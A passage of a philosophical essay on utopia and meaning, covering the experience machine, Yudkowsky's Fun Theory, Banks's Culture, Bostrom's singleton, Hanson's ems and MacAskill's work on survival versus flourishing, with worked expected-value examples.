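That last reason is hard to apply to a fully controlled universe, whose inhabitants may have made the mountains and the weather. Outside mathematics, the cellist would have little contact with anything nobody had designed. But people who live in cities are surrounded by designed things and don't usually feel cut off from reality. The cellist's friends exist and can surprise her, and when she believes that one of them has forgiven her, she can be right or wrong, whereas in Nozick's tank she would always be wrong.

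The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. In a study published in 2010, he asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and to say whether they would disconnect. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% said they would. The figure was 13% among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

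If the students had valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave, even for prison. De Brigard concluded that attachment to the status quo explains much of the resistance to Nozick's machine. But about half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives were willing to give up everyone they knew to return to them, which suggests that reality mattered to them too. The groups had only 24 students each, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

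Attachment to the life one has isn't always a bias. The psychologist Joshua Greene wrote a version of the experience machine thought experiment in which you wake in a white room in the year 2659. A woman explains that your present life is a program you chose about forty years ago, and that the company interrupts its clients every ten years to check that they are satisfied. If you continue, you will forget the conversation, and your friends and family will be there as before. A mother who goes back to feed her children may be mistaken about whether she has any, but she isn't acting out of an irrational fear of change.

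In experiments by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people would enter the classic experience machine, 53% would take a pill that changed their experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their abilities. Some of the resistance must be to the machine itself, since many more people accepted a pill that changed their experiences. The 89% is less informative, because a pill that improves someone's abilities leaves her in touch with the world and has no obvious drawback.

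In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked people about a future in which everyone is connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it a good future to achieve. This question comes closest to the choice a whole civilisation would face, and the result suggests that few people would vote for universal wireheading now, though none of the respondents had tried it. Taken together, the answers suggest that people care about contact with reality, but that many would give it up for relief from a bad enough life.

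### Rules and steering

A person can be fully in touch with reality and still have little say in what happens to her. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* approaches this through the law. He had long thought that courts followed precedent out of a foolish respect for the past, since later judges may know better. He then learned the usual justification, that people can make plans and sign contracts only if they can predict how a court will rule. The law gives them a predictable environment in which to improve their own lives.

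Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could harm people by helping them too much. Its help could break the connection between their choices and what happens to them, or they could come to rely on it so completely that they stopped trying, as some heirs to hundred-million-dollar trust funds do. He rejects the solution of having the AI pretend that it won't step in and then do so anyway, because people want to steer their own lives, and not merely believe that they do.

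His AI that tops up your earnings to a million dollars breaks the connection. If *y* is what you would earn on your own, and is less than a million:

total with the top-up = y + (1,000,000 − y) = 1,000,000

total with a flat gift of a million = y + 1,000,000

If you earn $999,750, a flat gift of $1 million is 4,000 times as large as the $250 that would top you up to $1 million. Yet Yudkowsky thinks the gift interferes less with your life, because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. Welfare systems face the same choice. A benefit that falls by a pound for every pound of wages removes the financial reason to do low-paid work, while an unconditional payment doesn't.

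The essay then imagines a third AI that wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, and gives you a million because it foresees that you will earn the rest. You receive the same gift and finish with the same total, so it seems strange to object to this AI and not to the previous one. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested asking what each AI would have done if you had worked less. The previous AI would still have given you a million, while the third would have made up the difference. This seems to be the right test, and it doesn't require any theory about the AI's inner workings.

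Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules and no meddling. People pray to gods because gods might make an exception. Nobody prays to gravity to ignore their aeroplane, because they understand that gravity doesn't adapt to individuals, and so they learn to build aeroplanes. He wants the improved rules to be stable and simple enough for people to use in the same way. (He gives modern legal systems a "low Fail", since no one can know all the regulations.)

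Another reader doubted that good rules could be that simple. "Damaged cells stop dividing" might work like a law of physics, but "nobody suffers violence they didn't agree to" requires something that can tell a boxing match from an assault. The reader feared that people would end up in a world run by a fairly friendly but alien mind. Someone pointed out in reply that judges also reason in complicated ways, and that people can predict them because they reason in similar ways. So the rules may need a mind to apply them, and that mind would have to behave like a good referee, who makes hundreds of decisions in a match without caring who wins.

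### The Culture and its Minds

In Iain M. Banks's Culture, manners take the place of laws, and people who want something can ask a Mind, a superintelligent AI. By the standard of *Free to Optimize*, asking a Mind is like praying to a god who usually answers.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, another Fun Theory essay, Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's Minds have become the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help fight the White Witch, but Aslan defeats her, and he had mustered an army before they arrived. Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around. He would like people to grow into greater-than-human minds at their own pace, whereas the Culture's citizens hardly seem to get cleverer with age and usually choose to die after about four hundred years.

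Banks writes in *A few notes on The Culture* that people aboard the starships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He also thinks that people hate to feel useless, so the Culture can adjust the amount of human supervision in its factories to match the number of people who want to do it. Its main remedy for this feeling is Contact, the organisation that explores other civilisations and sometimes interferes in them for their own good. Few citizens work for Contact, but its good works let the rest feel indirectly useful.

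The philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) argues in *Why the Culture Wins* that work gives most people their main sense of meaning, and that hobbies can't replace it because people could give them up and nothing would change. He therefore thinks the people of the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels where no one has to work, badly need another source of meaning. Horza, the hero of the first Culture novel, fights for an empire of religious fanatics because their lives at least seem serious to him. Heath also sees something sinister in Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other societies. Contact gives the Culture's people a purpose, but its work turns other societies into copies of the Culture, much as a chain letter gets people to make more chain letters.

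Heath's argument works better for stamp collecting than for optional activities in general. To matter, an activity needs someone who would miss it, and friendship can meet that condition even though it is optional too. If the singer stopped seeing the cellist, for example, it would matter to her.

The Culture's Contact section would have no one to help in a fully controlled universe, because a civilisation that had put the whole reachable universe in order would have no poorer or crueller neighbours. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he asks what happens when the Culture runs out of victims to rescue. He argues that if its life isn't good enough to justify itself, rescuing others so that they can share it won't justify it either.

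Some people defend the Culture. One reader of his essay argued that people have always produced conquerors who wreck things for everyone else, and that the Minds protect against them. The encyclopedia entry *The Culture* quotes a commentator who thinks only benign machines could make a liberal anarchy possible, because they put power beyond corruption, "which means out of human control". Other readers didn't mind being minor characters. One said he wouldn't be the main character anyway. Another pointed out that people call a plumber when a tap breaks. He admitted that he broods about his lack of self-reliance when he calls one, but thought this was a failing and not something to design a world around.

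They have a point, since in a world of eight billion people hardly anyone is a main character except to family and friends, and the Minds leave those relationships alone. Banks adds that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Anyone can call a vote on anything. When the majority went to war, a large minority broke away and declared itself neutral. Citizens can also leave for good, though they lose access to the Culture's technology.

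This is a good defence of the Culture as a place for individuals to live, but a weaker defence of it as a society that governs itself, because machines usually carry out whatever the people vote for. Banks says that when passengers ask a starship to detour past a supernova, even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen. The passengers could do very little if the Minds ever stopped pretending.

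### A climber who changes her mind

Some people might want places where no Mind is listening. Alexander liked only a few sentences in *Deep Utopia* without reservation, and they were about zones where utopia has been suspended. In such a zone, someone who falls into a crevasse can't have a machine carry her back to bed, and if she dies, her death is permanent.

Suppose a woman enters an uncontrolled area to climb a mountain where about one climber in a hundred dies, roughly the rate on Everest in recent decades. She has signed a statement refusing rescue. On the third day she falls, breaks a leg and shouts that she regrets it and wants to come out.

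The case for leaving the climber there is that she asked to be left, and that the zone won't be what its visitors want if help always comes. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders when he heard the Sirens, and they were right to ignore him. But he knew the song would cloud his judgement, and once the ship had passed the island he could be glad they had kept their word. The climber may be thinking clearly, and if nobody comes, she won't live to be glad of it.

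If rescuers come and she did mean her original statement, she will be angry, but she can climb again next year. This difference favours rescue, especially for people who might otherwise live for thousands of years. If one climb in a hundred is fatal, someone who climbs every year has about an even chance of surviving 69 climbs and a 5% chance of surviving 300.

The refusal is also unpleasant. On an ordinary mountain, nobody may be able to reach her. In the zone, a machine could save her in a second but has orders not to, so her death would result partly from somebody's policy. The builders could avoid this by putting the mountain a light-hour from the nearest machine. No call could then bring help in less than two hours, so nobody would have to listen to her and refuse.

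Alexander suggests a safe word, agreed in advance, and leaves open whether zones without one should be legal. If nine in ten of the climbers who would otherwise have died could say it and did, deaths would fall from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The zone could also require climbers to say it twice, ten minutes apart, to separate a settled wish from a moment of panic. For some climbers, even a safe word with this delay would bring back the problem of the shortcut that is always open.

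A risk is just as real when someone chooses it, as skydivers do, but being able to cancel it changes what is at risk. A climber who can call for rescue with a safe word is in little danger of dying, unless she is knocked unconscious or is too proud to use it. She can still fail to reach the summit, and perhaps waste the two years she spent preparing. Marathon runners can also drop out whenever they like, and nobody thinks their efforts are fake. Whether cancellable risk is enough depends on what she wanted from the climb. The safe word takes away very little if she wanted something difficult that she might fail at, but nearly everything if she wanted to face death. To face death, she would have to give up the safe word and accept that some people who want the same thing will call for help and die without it.

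### Forgetting, and a century as Napoleon

The climber could be safe and still feel as frightened as someone in real danger if she arranged to forget that rescue was available. She would then be wrong about her situation, as people in Nozick's experience machine are, although she would have agreed to it beforehand.

Alexander takes the idea much further. A person tired of bliss might move to an Amish-style farming village where people would go hungry if the corn failed. Or he might spend a century in a simulation as Napoleon, born in Corsica in 1769 with no memory of any other life. The simulation could skip the dull stretches, or let him invade Cancún instead of Russia. Iain M. Banks's Culture has similar entertainments for would-be tyrants, including games so absorbing that players can forget the real world exists.

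Nozick's second objection is weaker here. If the man makes his own decisions in the simulation, he can be brave or cruel in it. Alexander imagines someone who lives through a simulated nineteenth-century America, then wakes to find that he had owned slaves and never questioned it. He would be ashamed, and learning that there had been no plantation wouldn't help much. Metz would probably be less impressed by the man's victories in the simulation. He suspects that soap operas and video games fail to confer great meaning partly because they engage people with imaginary or virtual things.

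The other people in the simulation are a bigger problem. Napoleon's Russian campaign killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. If the simulated people can feel, nobody should start that war to relieve one man's boredom. If they can't, he will spend a hundred years without meeting anyone conscious, and the wife he loves will feel nothing for him. Volunteers could play the other parts, but some would have to agree to suffer injuries such as frostbite. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* proposed creating new minds as companions, with preferences that guaranteed they would never resent how they came to exist. These companions wouldn't complain about their creation, but they could still be treated badly.

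A man who has forgotten that he is in a simulation can't ask to leave it. Greene's woman in the white coat suggests a partial solution, in which the operators wake him every ten years, remind him who he is and let him choose again. But if he became miserable in the second year, he would have to wait about eight more years before he could choose to leave.

### Many communities

Alexander imagines an archipelago of places with different amounts of utopia. People could move between them as their tastes changed. Nozick had proposed something similar in the last part of the book that contains the experience machine. He listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubted that any one society could be best for all of them. He concluded that utopia should be a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of any kind,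 as strict as their members like, so long as no community forces its way of life on outsiders.

This would suit the cellist, the climber and the man who wants to be Napoleon, and nobody would have to decide which of them was right about meaning. But it doesn't settle how to respond to the climber's shout. She has a right to leave the zone, but she has agreed to give it up. Nozick believed that a free system would even let people sell themselves into slavery, so he would presumably have let her sign away her rescue. People who find strict communities acceptable because members can leave should hesitate to agree with him.

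Children are an even harder case, because a girl born in the farming village never chose to depend on the harvest. Nozick saw that children would need to learn about the other communities open to them, but that would not help a four-year-old in a famine. If outside machines fed the children whenever the corn failed, their parents would know it and would lose much of the seriousness they had come for, though most people would think that loss acceptable to keep the children fed.

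The framework also needs a power stronger than any community, to stop one from conquering another. It would leave a good deal uncontrolled, but only inside borders guarded by that power. People would have to decide what the power may do, whether to allow zones without a safe word, and how old someone must be to enter one. Alexander notes that many philosophers have considered politics the most human activity, and that such questions would remain however rich people became. Machines could predict the consequences of each answer better than any voter, but the decisions depend partly on what people are willing to live with. People would still have something serious to argue about if the machines left those decisions to them.

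## How survival and fulfilment are related

The power that stops Nozick's communities from conquering one another would help keep them all alive but might also make their lives worse. Survival is the continued existence of a civilisation or its successors, and fulfilment is how good the survivors' lives and achievements are. People often plan to secure survival first and fulfilment later, which makes sense only if nothing they do to survive rules out a good life afterwards.

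### Survival as a precondition

Extinction would end all fulfilling lives, but Bostrom's idea of existential risk covers more than extinction. By his definition, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) restates, an existential risk threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. An inescapable worldwide tyranny would qualify, even if it kept ten billion people healthy for a million years. So would a takeover by machines that kept a few humans alive, as people do with endangered animals.

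Losing potential differs from losing the value people can expect. Suppose a tyrant seizes the world, and his subjects have one chance in a hundred of overthrowing him and building the best future they could have had. Their potential is intact, but the value they can expect has fallen by about 99%. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers definitions based on each. The coup is already a catastrophe if the definition is based on expected value, but if it is based on potential, the catastrophe comes only when the last chance of overthrowing the tyrant has gone.

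The philosopher William MacAskill treats survival and fulfilment as separate quantities. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, opens a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought by distinguishing Surviving, which means avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, from Flourishing, which is how good the future is if people avoid one. A supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), multiplies them:

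expected value = chance of survival × value of the future if people survive

Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. MacAskill's example gives people an 80% chance of surviving this century and a future a tenth as good as it could be, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Adding ten percentage points to each factor in turn gives:

more survival: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a gain of 0.01

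more fulfilment: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a gain of 0.08

Removing every risk of catastrophe would add only 0.02. Raising the value of the future from 0.1 to 0.125 would add the same amount, and raising it to 1 would add 0.72, or 36 times as much.

These comparisons don't show where people should put their effort. Adding ten points to fulfilment doubles the result here, while adding ten points to survival increases it by only an eighth. But increasing either factor by a tenth of its present size would give the same result, 0.088. The conclusion depends on how hard each improvement is, which MacAskill concedes is the weakest part of his case. He claims only that work on fulfilment is about as important as work on survival.

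Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, had argued a few months earlier that improving the long-term future is much harder than reducing existential risk, because its course is so complex and there is so little evidence about what would work. Forethought agrees that much of the work would need international rules, whereas a single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. But it argues that few problems are completely hopeless, and that people know too little about neglected ones to dismiss them. That seems a good reason to try some cheap projects, but not yet to move most of the money.

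### How a pleasant future could score a tenth

A future worth a tenth of the best might not seem grim to anyone living in it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free to live almost as they like, with war gone and nature restored. MacAskill thinks even a world like that might fall far short of the best feasible future, for example by wasting the resources of other solar systems or denying rights to digital minds that deserved them. The cellist's world might have the same faults, and she could live there happily for three hundred years without noticing them.

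Most people would not give up the common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Someone who cares only about expected value would refuse this gamble even if the utopia were worth just over a thousandth of the best future, so refusing it doesn't show that the utopia is close to the best possible. To show that the utopia is worth at least half as much as the best future, people would have to refuse a 50% chance of that future and a 50% chance of extinction.

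Forethought's formula also assumes that saving a civilisation saves an average one. Forethought corrects this with an example. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. On average, the risk is 20% and a surviving future is worth 0.1, as before. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world was badly run is 38 out of 40, or 95%. The future they have saved is then worth, on average:

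0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019

That is about a fifth of the value the simple formula suggests. The connection could also run the other way. If computers can be made far more efficient, AI might become dangerous sooner, but the survivors could do more good with each computer.

The formula also assumes that surviving is better than not surviving. A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, expects future people to be so different from us that their world is as likely to be bad as good by our standards. If the average future is worth nothing, raising the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 adds nothing, and if it is worth less than nothing, raising that chance makes matters worse. Moorhouse, who wrote some of the essays with MacAskill, replied that they had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures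 very unlikely. The objection weakens the case for survival more than the case for fulfilment, since people who expect a bad future have more reason to improve it.

Other readers were easier to persuade. In a February 2026 post, *The case for trying to make good futures better*, Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who works for Forethought, reports a dramatic change of mind after reading the series.

### Survival at the price of a worse life

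People might also have to choose between the two. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to nothing, but it would also bring permanent authoritarian control and less variety of culture and belief, making the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. If the future would otherwise be worth 1:

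without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

People should therefore refuse the world government unless the risk it removes is greater than 5%. Bostrom once proposed a rule, Maxipok, that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who followed this rule literally would choose the world government.

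Maxipok would give the right answer if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom has suggested that many good enough civilisations might gradually reach the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator who might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it, so the future would be about as good as he chose to make it.

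Some commenters on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it attacked a stricter rule than Bostrom had proposed, since he offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. One thought that most permanent mistakes would reduce the future's value by far more than 5%, and perhaps by over 90%, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values should govern it. This is a good practical defence of putting survival first, but it does not help with the choice about the world government, because the government that would save people would also endanger their values.

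### What competition might remove

Having no government could be worse. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could destroy fulfilment while civilisation kept growing richer and more complex. Both involve uploads, which are human minds scanned and run on computers.

In his first story, an upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can buy arithmetic more cheaply from a specialist. Later it also buys language, and then decisions about its personal life. Some uploads insist on doing these things themselves, as some people knit their own cardigans, but they gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually the economy may consist of specialised modules. It could be enormously productive, but it would contain no complete minds and perhaps nobody conscious to enjoy the results.

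In the other story, the workers remain conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Human beings enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship because creatures who enjoyed such things once did well, but such creatures may not always do well. Bostrom argues that people have no strong reason to rule out either outcome, though he predicts neither, and that the progress of the last few centuries is poor evidence against them. Incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, but uploads could copy themselves and double in number within days.

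A small advantage in growth would eventually give one group almost all the wealth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The workers reinvest everything and grow richer by 2% a year, while the players spend a little on music and parties and grow richer by 1.8%. After a thousand years the players own about 12% of the total, and after five thousand years about one part in 18,000. The players might not mind while they were still getting richer. But they would be in trouble when resources ran short, because the workers would have reached most of the remaining stars first and might also take what the players already had.

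Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, the way peacocks use their tails. Uploaded minds that reproduce by copying themselves have nobody to court, and they could prove their abilities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them. Some kinds of showing off are also not worth keeping. For example, chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

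### Central control as the remedy

Bostrom thinks banning ruthless competitors would not work for long. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves if they could, and others might develop the same wish later. Preventing this completely could require forbidding everyone to experiment or change. He calls such a society a fossilised world and considers it undesirable in itself.

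He would rather change which ways of life are financially rewarded. A government could tax uploads that outsource too much of their minds and use the money to support people who keep time for love and music. Voluntary donations might not achieve this. A million people could all want such lives to continue, but each might spend her money on something else because she knew her own donation would make almost no difference.

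The policy would also have to cover everyone. A country that taxed its most efficient workers would fall behind countries that did not, and its people would end up poor or would repeal the tax. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a universally shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement.

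People who worry that a fully controlled universe would be boring are likely to dislike this remedy, because a singleton must prevent any change that could overthrow it for as long as anyone wants protection. Bostrom answers that a singleton need not forbid novelty, because it could let people experiment and step in later if an experiment turned dangerous. That would work for a new kind of music but would be harder with a new kind of mind, which might have made a billion copies of itself before anyone could tell it was dangerous. A cautious singleton would therefore stop many harmless experiments as well.

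Competition would supply much of what critics say utopia lacks. The drudges Bostrom describes face real rivals, their efforts affect whether they survive, and nobody knows who will win. But they have no time for enjoyment, which suggests that being needed is not enough to make a life good.

### Hanson's happier competitors

The economist Robin Hanson takes a more favourable view of competition. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploads, or "ems", nearly all of them copies of the few hundred most productive people. Competition keeps their wages close to the cost of running them, and they work for most of their waking hours. But employers copy people who like working, and ems live in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or disease. They still have friends and fall in love.

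Hanson has argued elsewhere that most people in history lived near subsistence and still found life worth living, and that our own rich, leisurely period is a brief exception. He also worries that a world government could stagnate by suppressing the competition that exposes bad ideas. A singleton with no rivals might never discover that its policies were making people miserable.

Ems who love their work would be better off than Bostrom's drudges. Those who would choose the work even if they didn't need the wages come close to Suits's utopian carpenters. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of endless toil, but a weaker one to the fear that minds will break up into modules, because Hanson assumes that people can copy minds long before they can take them apart. He also thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two by the calendar, though ems would experience it as far longer because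 they think much faster than humans. Bostrom is concerned with what competition would do to minds after that.

### Universe 25

A civilisation that protected its people from competition might still fail if they stopped caring whether it continued. People often cite an experiment with mice as evidence that comfort has this effect.

In July 1968 John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into an enclosure about 2.6 metres square, which he called Universe 25. He gave them plenty of food, water and nesting material, and protected them from predators. The nesting boxes had room for 3,840 mice.

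After the first litters, the mouse population doubled about every 55 days and reached 620 by day 315. Growth then slowed, and the population peaked at 2,200 on day 560. By that time mothers were abandoning or attacking their young. Many males had given up defending territory, and some, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Hardly any mouse born after day 600 lived past weaning. In June 1972 there were 122 mice left, most of them too old to breed, and Calhoun expected the last male to die the following year. He published the results as "Death Squared" and told readers that he would mostly speak of mice but his thoughts were on man.

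Calhoun's mouse experiment is weak evidence that comfort is dangerous. The mice had the same food and safety on day 200, when they were breeding fastest, as on day 560. But the enclosure had become more crowded, with density peaking at more than 300 mice per square metre of floor. In the wild, young males that can't find a territory leave, but these could not get over the walls. Calhoun attributed the collapse to having more adults than social roles, with no way for them to leave. To show that comfort was the cause, he would have needed a second enclosure that was just as comfortable but had plenty of room. The experiment also followed only one colony, descended from eight inbred laboratory mice.

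People may not respond to crowding as mice do, either. In the 1970s the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put people in crowded rooms for a few hours and found little harm. The inhabitants of a fully controlled universe would have far more space than Freedman's subjects and could control how many children they had. If anything, the mouse experiments support Nozick's view that people should be able to leave a community that has no place for them.

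### Other ways to lose interest

A simple calculation gives a better reason than the mice do to worry that a civilisation could lose interest in continuing. If one person in ten thousand chose to die each year and nobody had children, a population of eight billion would halve about every 6,900 years and fall to one person after roughly 230,000 years. This could happen without anyone being miserable. Each person might feel after a few thousand years that she had done enough, as the Culture's citizens do after about four hundred. One birth a year for every ten thousand people would prevent the decline, so the civilisation would die out only if hardly anyone wanted children.

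Boredom could also make a few people dangerous. If one person in a billion became bored enough to try to wreck everything, a population of a hundred billion would include about a hundred such people. The civilisation would have to watch for them, which might make everyone else's life a little worse.

Bliss might be a greater threat to survival than boredom. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in comfortable underground rooms and rely on a machine for everything. When it begins to fail, they complain at first and then get used to the bad air and the foul bathwater. By the end nobody understands the machine well enough to repair it. Bored people might have opened it to see how it worked. A mature civilisation would presumably have machines that repaired each other, but someone who cared about the result would still have to check that they were doing what people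 wanted.

### Outlasting the stars

Even people who fully controlled the universe might be unable to stop it from decaying. The last ordinary stars will burn out in about a hundred trillion years. After that, a civilisation would have to live on whatever energy it had saved, so surviving longer could become the one practical task that people never finished.

Dyson hoped that there would always be more to learn, and he worked out how life might last long enough to learn it. In 1979 he proposed that living things should think more slowly as the universe cooled, because each thought would then use less energy, and sleep for longer and longer periods while they got rid of waste heat. He calculated that a society as complex as ours could have an endless number of thoughts using less energy in total than the Sun gives off in a day. The accelerating expansion of the universe probably rules this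 out, because it sets a temperature below which nothing can usefully cool.

A civilisation could still gain by waiting. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that one might sleep until the universe was much colder, when each unit of energy could do up to 10^30 times as much computing. Other researchers, including Hanson, dispute that it would have to wait to get the benefit. Sleeping would also be risky. If the sleepers had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being destroyed each year, they would have a 37% chance of waking after a trillion years. They would give up a good life they could certainly have now for a longer one they might never reach.

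Holding off the decay of the universe would be a good purpose in many ways, because the problem is real rather than invented to keep people busy, and the work would last for ages. But machines would do the engineering better. People could instead contribute restraint, which they can't delegate to machines, such as by giving up an energy-hungry pastime so that others could live later.

A civilisation can last longer, however, without its people experiencing more. If each thought uses the same energy at any speed, a civilisation that slows to a tenth of its present pace will last ten times as long but have the same number of thoughts. Someone who cares about concerts or conversations has no reason to prefer the slower version.

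It is hard to see how survival could justify itself. A civilisation that gathered energy only to survive, and survived only to gather more, would have none of what Bernard Williams called categorical desires, the desires that give people a reason to go on living.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a better argument for caring about survival. He asks readers to imagine learning that they will live a normal lifespan, but that everyone on Earth will die thirty days after they do. He thinks many people would lose heart, and that work such as cancer research would seem much less worthwhile. If he is right, people's present fulfilment depends partly on others surviving them. But they want others to survive because they value what those people will go on doing. The argument also doesn't show that people need an endless future, since most already believe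 the universe will run down eventually and still plan for their children's futures.

### Deciding too early

Surviving also gives people time to find out what is worth surviving for. MacAskill argues that we should act as though we have almost no idea what the best feasible future looks like, because we still have so much to learn about morality and what is possible. He therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which a society can guide itself towards a very good future without choosing one in advance. In a viatopia, existential risk would be low, many moral views could flourish, and people would think carefully before making important decisions.

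The danger is that somebody fixes society's values too early. If the citizens of ancient Athens had been able to fix their values for ever, the world might now be a democracy with slaves. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that the development of advanced AI, the founding of a world government or the division of outer space could make today's values permanent. It suggests treaties that lapse unless renewed, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and spreading power widely so that no single company or country decides for everyone.

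A simple example shows what waiting might be worth. Suppose people have two plans for the universe, one excellent and one worthless, and no idea which is which. If they commit themselves now, they can expect half of the best possible value. If they spend a century thinking, they will have an 80% chance of choosing correctly, but also a 5% chance of being wiped out first:

decide now: 0.5

wait a century: 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76

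Waiting is better as long as the risk is below 37.5%. But suppose a second century of thought would raise the chance of choosing correctly only from 80% to 81%. With the same 5% risk, waiting would have an expected value of 0.95 × 0.81, or 0.77, compared with 0.8 for deciding at once. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why keeping options open does not justify delaying forever, and why it is worth more in a world that is already safe.

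Early decisions may be less permanent than people fear. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that an AI with fixed values would keep learning, and that what it learned might change the meaning of the concepts used to define those values. This is not very reassuring, since values that change by accident can get worse as easily as better.

Keeping options open also requires someone to stop others from closing them. If one group can seize every star within reach, the rest need a power strong enough to prevent it, and that power could itself become tyrannical. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, would reduce some risks but raise the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Clauses that require a government's power to be renewed by vote help only if a government that loses the vote gives up power.

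Individuals can take precautions too. Before removing her taste for novelty, a woman could make what Bostrom calls a safety pact, which would let people she trusted reverse the change if they believed she would not have approved of the result. An upload could leave that decision to an unaltered copy of herself. The cellist could ask the friend who sings, as long as he kept his own taste for novelty until her experiment was over.
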